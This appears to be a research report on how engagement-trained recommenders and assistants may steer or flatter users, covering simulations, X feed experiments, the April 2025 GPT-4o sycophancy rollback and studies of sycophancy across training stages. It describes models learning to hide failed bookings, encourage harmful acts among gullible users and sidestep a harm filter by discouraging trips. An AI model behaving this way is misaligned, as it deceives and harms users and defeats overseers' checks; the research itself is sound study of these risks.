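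These users change according to one rule. When a left-wing user receives a right-wing article, the simulation multiplies their probability of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1. When a right-wing user receives a left-wing article, it likewise multiplies their probability of clicking on right-wing articles. Centrists' probabilities don't change, and no probability can rise above 0.75.

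The researchers trained the recommender by Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. They used its simplest version because it provably converges on the best policy, and set γ at 0.999, so later clicks counted almost as much as immediate ones. With a left-wing user, the trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, although the user rarely clicked on them. By the second half the user had become more left-wing, and the system showed mostly left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users.

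Suppose, for illustration, that the random factor averages 1.1. Showing the strong-left user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 expected clicks, but it raises the chance of a click on each later left-wing article from 0.40 to 0.44. Eight such articles make up the loss. Provoking the user therefore increases total expected clicks if done early in the session, but not near the end.

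For centrist users, whom it could not polarise, the system recommended what they already liked. It used the same three phases on four kinds of user that were absent from its training, and retraining produced the same strategy each time.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a simple rule that recommends the first ten articles at random and then sticks with the source that has received the most clicks per article. This nearly harmless rule got about as many clicks as the polarising strategy, and they find it worrying that training kept producing the polarising strategy anyway. But the result also means that deliberate polarisation gained little even in a simulation whose rules rewarded it, which supports the forum post's doubt that the gain would be detectable above the noise on a real platform.

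The polarising rule is uncertain. Kasirzadeh and Evans based it on studies in which exposure to opposing views made social media users more polarised. But Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues note in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) that large field experiments on feeds, including some that showed people more content from the other party, have found both increases and decreases in polarisation.

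Carroll and colleagues' simulation is closer to Russell's account. They represent tastes as directions on a circle, and their simulated users start near a single point. In two regions of the circle, users choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them there. Users also drift towards tastes they expect the feed to satisfy, a rule the researchers adapted from an economic model. A system trained on long-run engagement moved users' tastes into one of these regions and got 7.49 units of engagement, compared with 5.71 for a system that optimised only for the next choice.

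The ranking reverses when the same recommendations are judged by users' initial tastes, with the short-sighted system scoring 1.99 and the long-run system −0.08. To allow for natural change, Carroll and colleagues also judged the recommendations by the tastes users would have developed under random recommendations. The short-sighted system then scores 2.01 and the long-run system −1.09. They propose penalising systems for shifting users' tastes, a remedy discussed later.

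The short-sighted system also moved users in the same direction, though less far. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, show how this can happen without any planning. In their model a user's tastes p and an item q are both arrows of length 1. The user's liking for the item is the product p·q, which runs from −1 to 1. After each recommendation, the tastes move towards an item the user likes, or away from one they dislike:

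new p = p + η(p·q)q, rescaled to length 1

The number η sets how impressionable the user is. If the system shows the same item every time, and the user's initial liking for it is a₀, the liking after t showings, aₜ, satisfies

1/aₜ² − 1 = (1/a₀² − 1) / (1 + η)²ᵗ

If a user barely likes an item, at 0.1, and η is 0.5, their liking rises to 0.61 after five showings and 0.99 after ten. A recommender could therefore get almost perfect ratings by repeating any item the user slightly liked at first. The model leaves out boredom, which works against this, and Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people soon tire of very similar recommendations.

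Simulations like these can show that, under stated conditions, a recommender has an incentive to manipulate users and ordinary training will lead it to do so without anyone programming it to. They can't show how strongly real people respond, because the researchers specified how the simulated users respond. Carroll and colleagues chose their set-up so that the long-run system would act on the incentive, and they acknowledge that not every real setting has this property. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, only the recommender can change users' politics.

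Evidence from real platforms bears on three claims that are easy to confuse: that feeds amplify certain kinds of content, that feeds change people's opinions, and that systems learn to change people *in order to* earn more reward. The third claim is Russell's, and it goes further than the other two because a feed could amplify content or change opinions by accident.

### What feeds amplify

The evidence for amplification is good, at least on Twitter and its successor X. A 2023 audit by Milli and colleagues found that the tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking selected expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the latest tweets from accounts users followed. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations.

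Milli and colleagues used a chronological feed as the baseline because people might see angry tweets simply by following angry accounts. Tweets in the ranked feed were angrier than those in the chronological feed, even though users said they liked the ranked feed's political tweets less. The results were similar when GPT-4 labelled the tweets instead of readers.

When Milli and colleagues rebuilt the feed from users' survey answers, it still contained as many attacks on the other side as the original. In a variant, they broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side.

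*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) measured amplification again in summer 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company. Hundreds of participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both their algorithmic and chronological feeds.

| | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Average likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |
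| Posts from news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |

The algorithm favoured posts that already had high engagement. It also raised the share of conservative posts more than liberal ones, though liberal posts remained more common in this sample. The largest political change was that activists and entertainment replaced news organisations.

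Results from one platform may not hold for another. According to Milli and colleagues, studies of YouTube found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that many were looking for them. Before these studies, many people suspected that YouTube's recommendations led viewers step by step to extreme videos.

### What feeds do to opinions

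Milli and colleagues also asked readers how each political tweet made them feel about the two political sides. Tweets from the ranked feed made them feel worse about their opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own side, by 0.08. The researchers warn that these reactions to individual tweets may not last.

Gauthier and colleagues tested for longer-term effects. At the time, X users could choose between an algorithmic "For you" tab and a chronological "Following" tab. About 76% of the participants were using the algorithmic feed before the study, and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. The study tested both switching the algorithm on for people who had not been using it and switching it off for people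 who had.

Switching it on changed some opinions. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who moved to the algorithmic one were:

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities, such as immigration and crime
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable
- 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively

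An index combining all the questions on policy and current events shifted 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Party identification and feelings about the two parties did not change detectably. The shift in opinions came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. A small sample is unlikely to be the reason, because this part of the study had about 3,760 participants, compared with about 1,200 in the part where an effect was found.

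The most likely explanation is the accounts people followed. After seven weeks, 11.7% of users who had switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one followed at least one conservative account in the researchers' data, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. People still follow these accounts after switching the algorithm off, so the accounts' posts appear in their chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues reconstructed what each group would have seen on a chronological feed and found that people who had used the algorithm would have seen 60% more posts from conservative accounts.

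This is close to the forum post's example of a viewer who discovers a new channel, since some users may have discovered commentators they would have liked anyway. But users' answers to questions about Ukraine and the Trump investigations also changed, so the feed affected what people believed as well as what they could find.

The evidence that the effects last is indirect. Nature Asia's press summary, *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), describes them as persisting after users return to a chronological feed, but the study never turned the algorithm on and then off for the same person. Persistence is inferred from longstanding users of the algorithm. Their opinions did not change when they stopped using it, but nobody had measured their opinions from before they started.

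People who had chosen the chronological feed were also slightly older than those who kept the default, used X more often and were more likely to have a college education. Reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, but the researchers can't rule out differences in personality, such as a greater desire for control.

Piccardi and colleagues isolated the effect of hostile political posts instead of comparing whole feeds. In the summer of 2024, they had 1,256 X users install a browser extension that reordered their feeds as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. Such posts made up about 10.6% of what participants saw before the intervention.

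For a week, the extension either pushed hostile posts far down the feed or inserted extra ones. Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more ended 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with about three years of change in American partisan feeling. Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be very small. The evidence is stronger because the two interventions moved feelings in opposite directions. Almost three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were less likely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

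Users surveyed within the feed also reported less anger and sadness when hostile posts were pushed down, and more when such posts were added. These emotional effects had disappeared by the end-of-study survey.

### Why did the Meta experiments find nothing?

The largest earlier experiment on feed ranking seems to contradict these results. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. This changed the political content people saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation. Related experiments, which reduced content from like-minded sources or removed reshared posts, did not detectably change attitudes either.

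Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the Meta experiment only switched the algorithm off. Suppose an algorithm shifts users' opinions by 0.12 standard deviations in their first weeks, and the shift lasts even after the algorithm is switched off. If researchers later move half of a group of longstanding users to a chronological feed, both halves will still have the shift, so the experiment will find no effect even though the algorithm had one. Like the Meta experiment, the experiment that switched the algorithm off on X found no effect.

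Studies in which people leave a platform altogether fit this explanation, because leaving also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised. A similar experiment in 2020 found a fall in support for Trump, though the effect did not meet the researchers' own threshold for significance.

The results also depend on which outcome is measured. Gauthier and colleagues detected changes in opinions about current events but, like the Meta researchers, none in polarisation. Party loyalty and feelings about the other side may be too settled for a general change of feed to shift them in a few weeks. Replacing an algorithmic feed with a chronological one also changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. On X, for example, it brings back posts from news outlets and removes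 entertainment as well as posts from activists. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the posts most likely to cause hostility, which may be why they detected an effect on feelings towards the other party after a week.

None of these experiments measures how ranking affects what people post. If angry posts reach more readers, politicians and publishers may write more of them, and those posts will appear in chronological feeds too. A comparison of two feeds on the same platform can't detect this effect, because both groups read posts written for the algorithm.

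The Meta result may simply be correct for Facebook and Instagram in 2020. X is a more political platform, and Gauthier and colleagues stress that their findings depend on the period and on the preferences of X's owner. Testing their explanation properly would require switching the algorithm on for Facebook users who had never had it, and such users are hard to find.

### Do systems learn to steer people because it pays?

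Field experiments therefore support the claims that some feeds amplify divisive content and that a feed can shift opinions. None of them tests whether a system learned to shift opinions because doing so raised its reward. When Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022, nobody had measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. The later experiments on X measured changes in users, but not whether those changes raised the ranking system's reward.

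X's algorithm is also a poor example of a system that plans ahead, because its published formula has no term for how a post will change the reader. It could still change users' opinions as a side effect of promoting posts that get immediate reactions, as the short-sighted system did in Carroll and colleagues' simulation. Gauthier and colleagues found that engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations when people moved to the algorithmic feed, but a feed with more engaging posts would explain that rise even if users' politics stayed the same.

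Piccardi and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that making people hostile is profitable. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Neither adding nor removing hostile posts had a significant effect on visits, reposts or time spent on X. But a week may be too short to see a delayed increase in engagement, and the researchers note that a larger study might find small differences.

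Other systems are better candidates. Facebook has experimented with using reinforcement learning to decide when to send notifications, and Carroll and colleagues cite work at YouTube and Meta on recommenders trained by reinforcement learning. To test whether such a system steers its users, a platform could compare it with a version trained on the same data to maximise only immediate reward. It would be evidence of steering if the long-run version changed people's tastes more, got fewer clicks at first, and got more later *because* those tastes had changed. Outsiders can't run this test without the platform's cooperation.

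A company might also end up steering users without any system that plans ahead. Platforms test new versions of a ranking algorithm on some of their users and tend to keep the versions that bring people back. A version that happens to change people's tastes in a profitable direction will do well in the test, even if it wasn't designed to change them. In the worked example, a user with one session a day produces 11.1 clicks over two weeks if the feed steers them and 8.4 if it serves their present tastes, so an ordinary two-week launch test would be long enough to select the steering version.

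## What happens when an assistant is trained on its users' approval?

Companies test a new version of an assistant on some users before release, much as platforms test a new feed. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had done well in such a test. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI withdrew the update days later because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning that it agreed with or flattered users when the situation called for correction or qualification. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

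### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. They included fresher data, changes to how ChatGPT used its memory of a user, and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not say how much each change contributed.

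The five replies to the user with the weak business plan show how a modest change of weights can have a large effect. Suppose a developer combines the thumbs-up rate r with a second reward that happens to equal true value v:

combined reward = w × r + (1 − w) × v

At w = 0.8, the warm reply with warnings scores 0.70, mild flattery 0.68 and extravagant flattery 0.56, so a maximiser gives the warm reply. At w = 0.9, the warm reply still scores 0.70, but mild flattery scores 0.74 and extravagant flattery 0.755, so the maximiser gives extravagant flattery, the worst reply in the table. If the second reward penalised flattery less heavily, the maximiser would switch to flattery at a lower w.

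OpenAI's automated evaluations of the new model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The user trial measured thumbs-up ratings, which of two replies users preferred, and how they used the model. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well in a test that counts them, whether or not it serves users better.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each model at length before launch, had said that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the evaluations used to decide on the launch measured it. OpenAI launched the model because users had responded well, and later said this was the wrong decision.

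The release finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem, and that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testers and let volunteers try some models early. In a shorter statement that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction and offer more personalisation.

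### Training on simulated approval

OpenAI changed too many things at once for the episode to show what training on approval does by itself. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was small even then and had been trained by Meta to avoid harmful replies.

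In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and a second language model simulated each user's rating of the conversation. The researchers marked especially well-rated conversations with a thumbs-up and especially badly rated ones with a thumbs-down. They then trained the model to make the first kind more likely and the second less likely, and started the next round with the updated model. They did this in four settings, with about 128,000 different opening situations in all.

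| Setting | Simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewards encouragement | To encourage it, sometimes with advice on how to do it |
| Booking | Asks for a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error | To claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
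| Politics | Reveals a political opinion while asking a question | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the original model had behaved well in nearly all of these situations. The model learned to lie about failed bookings by trial and error, because replies that hid the failure earned better ratings. The same kind of change appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

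In these first experiments, every user rewarded the harmful replies. That is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value a difficult truth. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the simulated patients into two groups, and only one group, which they call *gameable* users, rewarded harmful replies. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

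Even if only 2% of users are gameable, the model can still learn to give them harmful encouragement, because it can reply differently to each group. Suppose ordinary users rate good advice at 0.9, while gameable users rate it at 0.4 and harmful encouragement at 0.9. Giving everybody good advice produces an average rating of 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.89. Giving good advice to ordinary users and harmful encouragement to gameable ones raises the average to 0.90. The difference is only 0.01 across all users, but it is 0.5 in conversations with gameable users, and the model learns how to reply to them from those conversations.

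The model identified gameable users from the background information in the conversation, which often implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The effect persisted when the researchers left out the statement that these users were gullible.

### Safeguards that partly backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy setting, even when these examples made up three-quarters of the data.

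They then used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. Filtering often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage the trip instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This may be harder to detect than a false claim about a booking, because a traveller would soon notice a missing ticket but might never realise why the assistant had mentioned the weather.

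The filter worked better on the therapy and political data, where it removed many of the openly harmful conversations, but the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. Repeated training can apparently turn a slight tendency in acceptable examples into behaviour the judge would have rejected.

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the harm caused by training on gameable ratings. Scores on two sycophancy tests and a toxicity test often did not change, and when 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding safety data to the training improved the scores but did not remove the harm in the therapy setting, so a developer who relied on these tests could have wrongly concluded that the safeguard worked.

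The researchers also had one therapy model write out its reasoning before replying, and it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at a reply, so this is weak evidence that the model intended to manipulate anyone.

### How realistic are the simulated ratings?

As with the simulated recommender users, the researchers decided how users respond. They acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic, because users who take the harmful action have a good experience and then rate the assistant more highly. The conversations were only one or two exchanges long. Training on conversations of up to ten steps was unstable and did not make the models noticeably more harmful.

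The booking setting needs the fewest assumptions about users. Users can't penalise an error they can't see, so anyone might thank an assistant for a booking that only appears to have succeeded. For the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues argue that their simulation only has to be accurate for a small minority of users. This is reasonable, but that minority must also be recognisable from what they write. Real users' ratings are probably noisier than simulated ones, although a large company would have far more conversations to learn from.

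Williams and colleagues did not train on real people's ratings, partly for ethical reasons. They cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead real annotators about factual and programming questions. Paid annotators should be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, but it can get a lot of information about a user from their messages.

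### How real users rate harmful conversations

Conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, provide evidence on whether people approve of replies that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million of these conversations for *disempowerment potential*, meaning that Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make value judgments on the user's behalf or take over personal decisions. In some conversations, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it declared a partner "toxic" or wrote romantic messages that people seemed to send word for word.

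Anthropic estimates that severe cases occurred in between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 conversations, depending on the subject. They were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health than in technical ones.

The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. This was true for all three kinds of distortion and all subjects.

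Ratings also depended on whether people had noticed the harm. Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. But ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's judgment or sent messages it wrote, and these conversations often included signs of regret. One group of users said "it wasn't me" about messages they had sent. A thumbs-up given before the user sends the message can't reflect that regret.

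This supports the simulations' assumption that some people reward replies that may harm them, but it does not show that Claude learned to target such people. Users choose whether to leave a rating, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, had the same bias. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering replies and used the reward model to choose the best of up to 32 replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to each prompt (best-of-n selection). Choosing from more replies barely changed the rate of disempowering ones, so the reward model neither shared the bias in users' ratings nor corrected for it.

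### Does sycophancy come from preference training?

Many researchers trace sycophancy to people's preferences. The main source for this view is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), which found sycophancy in five assistants. It also found that people comparing two replies were more likely to choose the one that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. Its lead author, Mrinank Sharma, also led the Claude study.

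Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimisation turns such a bias into behaviour. If p is the share of replies that are sycophantic before training, then under light optimisation pressure β,

change in p ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average reward of sycophantic replies − average reward of the others)

In the five-reply example, the two flattering replies have a combined probability of 0.10 and an average thumbs-up rate of 0.815. The other three average 0.489. Each unit of β therefore initially adds about 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.326, or 2.9 percentage points, to the share of flattery. This increase is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of flattery, so training amplifies sycophancy most when the model already gives both kinds of reply, and not at all if it never flatters anyone.

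Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement earned the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, while correction was favoured on most of them. Best-of-n selection made sycophancy more common on the questions where agreement scored higher and less common on the rest.

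### What changes at each stage

Three fully documented families of models allow a more direct test, because their developers released a copy after each stage of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) ran three sycophancy tests on these copies. SycEval challenges the model's correct answers to mathematical and medical questions and counts how often the model switches to a wrong one. In the opinion test, a user describes their views and asks the model to choose between two positions, so a model that ignored the user's views would agree with them about 50% of the time. ELEPHANT uses requests for personal advice and similar messages to measure whether a model validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

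The scores below are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.

| Test | Model | Pre-trained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
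| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, every score was already at least 92% of its level after preference training. The largest later increase, in OLMo 3's agreement with opinions, came from a final stage that rewarded answers a program could check and didn't use anyone's approval.

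These models are small, and supervised fine-tuning may itself pass on the effects of preference training, because larger models already trained on preferences wrote many of the example answers. Yang and colleagues can't trace this influence because the larger models' full training recipes are secret.

Preference training had a much larger effect in another experiment on OLMo 3. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked the model multiple-choice questions and challenged its correct answers with messages such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The model gave up 12% of its correct answers after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference training. SycEval's challenges are harder to resist because they propose a specific wrong answer and sometimes cite an invented paper. The fine-tuned model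 already gave in to them 60.5% of the time, which left less room for an increase.

The sycophancy in this experiment came from preference data based on model size rather than human approval. For half of OLMo 3's preference data, the developers took the preferred replies from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion, assuming the larger model would write better. But the larger model was also 22.5 times as likely to abandon a correct answer. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that did so 35% of the time. When Blank and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected replies, the rate was 0.6%.

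Hardly any examples showed a user challenging an answer. The researchers found 11 in the whole dataset in which a user corrected a fact, and none in which the assistant wrongly gave in. The model seems to have picked up the larger model's tendency from many small differences between ordinary replies. Filtering out the most suspicious examples therefore had little effect unless it removed a large part of the data.

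### Two kinds of sycophancy

Researchers disagree about where in training sycophancy starts, partly because their tests measure different behaviours. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 models from five families on multiple-choice questions. It distinguishes deferring to a claim that comes with the question from abandoning an answer after the user objects.

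When a question came with a suggested answer, researchers measured how strongly the model preferred its own answer to the suggested one, and how much the suggestion reduced that lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the reduction is at least as large as the lead. If a suggestion reduces the lead by 2 units, a model with a lead of 1 switches and a model with a lead of 4 does not, although the suggestion influenced both equally. Training after pre-training made leads about two to twenty times larger, so a finished model can change its answers less often even if it gives users' claims just as much weight.

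Every pre-trained model already deferred to claims in the question and gave more weight to a professor's claims than to those of a stranger who was usually wrong. Later training largely preserved how the models ranked sources.

Pre-trained models mostly kept their answers when the user said only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Every model with further training abandoned its answers more often than its pre-trained version did. On questions they were unsure about, the released versions typically abandoned more than half of their correct answers. In the Tülu 3 family, this tendency was strongest after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then reduced it, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

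When the user's second message named a wrong alternative, the further-trained models switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. For most of the models, their confidence in the original answer made little difference. Yao and colleagues interpret this as compliance, because a model that treated the objection as evidence would keep its most confident answers more often.

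*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that pre-trained models generally give way much less. SycEval gave pre-trained models the highest scores, which seems to contradict this. But half of its challenges appear before the question, so they test whether a model defers to a claim before it has answered. For the other half, Yang and colleagues gave pre-trained models a transcript ending with "Revised Answer:", which encourages a model trained to continue text to give a different answer.

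Yao and colleagues mainly tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and judged each answer by a single letter. Models that reason at length before answering may behave differently.

### Why live ratings are a different signal

The open models provide little evidence about the effect of training on user ratings, because their preference data did not come from users. OLMo 3's developers ranked replies by the size of the model that wrote them or by a GPT model's judgment. In Tülu 3, a GPT model ranked the replies. A small effect of preference training in these families does not rule out a large effect of user ratings in ChatGPT. Supervised fine-tuning also leaves a model that flatters only some of the time, and a biased reward can amplify flattery most in such a model.

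Data from human judges come closer to live ratings. Researchers at Meta examined three collections of people's choices between replies (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026, *From Preference Data to Personalization*). They measured how often the preferred reply was more agreeable than the alternative, minus how often it was less agreeable. They also checked whether the user's claim deserved agreement, since agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophantic.

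| Dataset | Who chose | Margin for agreeable replies, all claims | Margin on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers playing the user | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public website | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | −2.3% |

Overall, people preferred agreeable replies by small margins, which were often largest where agreement was appropriate. The exception that matters most for ChatGPT is Chatbot Arena, where people vote on replies to their own questions. Its users strongly favoured agreeable replies when a claim about morals or relationships was invalid. The margin in this dataset also rose from 7.8% for low-stakes claims to 16.3% for high-stakes ones.

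Shapira and colleagues suggest that the bias may arise because raters prefer replies that match their own beliefs. If so, it should be strongest when the person who wrote the question also judges the answer, as with a thumbs-up button. The Arena result on moral claims fits this conjecture, but the larger overall margin among paid workers doesn't. The datasets also differ in their questions and instructions, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on any of them. A better test would have both strangers and the people who wrote the questions rate the same replies, then train a model on each set of ratings.

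### Warmth and personalisation

A developer can make an assistant more sycophantic without using ratings. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the assistant's replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same content, then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

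The warmer models' error rates on questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 points when the user also expressed emotion. Sadness had a particularly strong effect.

Fine-tuning in general does not explain the result. The researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. The warm models also scored about as well as before on most tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a developer checking only those tests would probably have missed the problem. Instructing the models to be warm, without training them, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

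Written standards can have the same side effect when a language model does the rating. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. One rule for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views". For each of 20 values, the researchers trained a small model on rules that emphasised the value and, separately, on rules that emphasised its opposite. Inappropriate agreement appeared in 39.9% of replies after the first kind of training and 36.9% after the second. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to encourage agreement, and with 20 randomly chosen values the effect went in both directions.

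Personalisation had a larger effect, and it required no training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of a fictional user, followed by a message written for that user and designed to invite undeserved agreement. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different user made little difference, so the extra text alone was not the cause.

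Earlier conversations that revealed a user's personality also increased agreement, while a long exchange about science and programming slightly reduced it. The profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the question, which suggests that a memory system might help somewhat by leaving the profile out when a user needs a factual correction. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The profiles in the Meta experiment were invented and detailed, whereas an assistant's memory of a real person is often incomplete, so the effect in everyday use could be smaller.

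## Do AI systems make people's views more alike, or more extreme?

An assistant that agrees with every user could push people with different opinions further apart. But many of them also use it to draft essays, emails and reviews, which could make their writing more alike. *Flattening*, also called homogenisation, is a loss of variety in the views or writing of different people. *Hardening* is a shift towards a more extreme or more confident version of a view someone already held.

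Suppose four people hold views on a scale from −5 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly for):

| | Views | Standard deviation | Gap between the two sides' averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −4, −2, 2, 4 | 3.16 | 6 |
| After flattening | −2, −1, 1, 2 | 1.58 | 3 |
| After hardening | −5, −4, 4, 5 | 4.53 | 9 |

The flattened numbers could come from four essays that each average the writer's view with a model's neutral position of 0. The hardened numbers could come from four private conversations in which the model agrees with whatever each person says. Both can happen to the same four people, so that their essays become more alike while their opinions move apart. A system can also push people in one direction, as X's algorithmic feed did. If it moves everyone equally, the spread of views stays the same.

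### Essays written with a model's help

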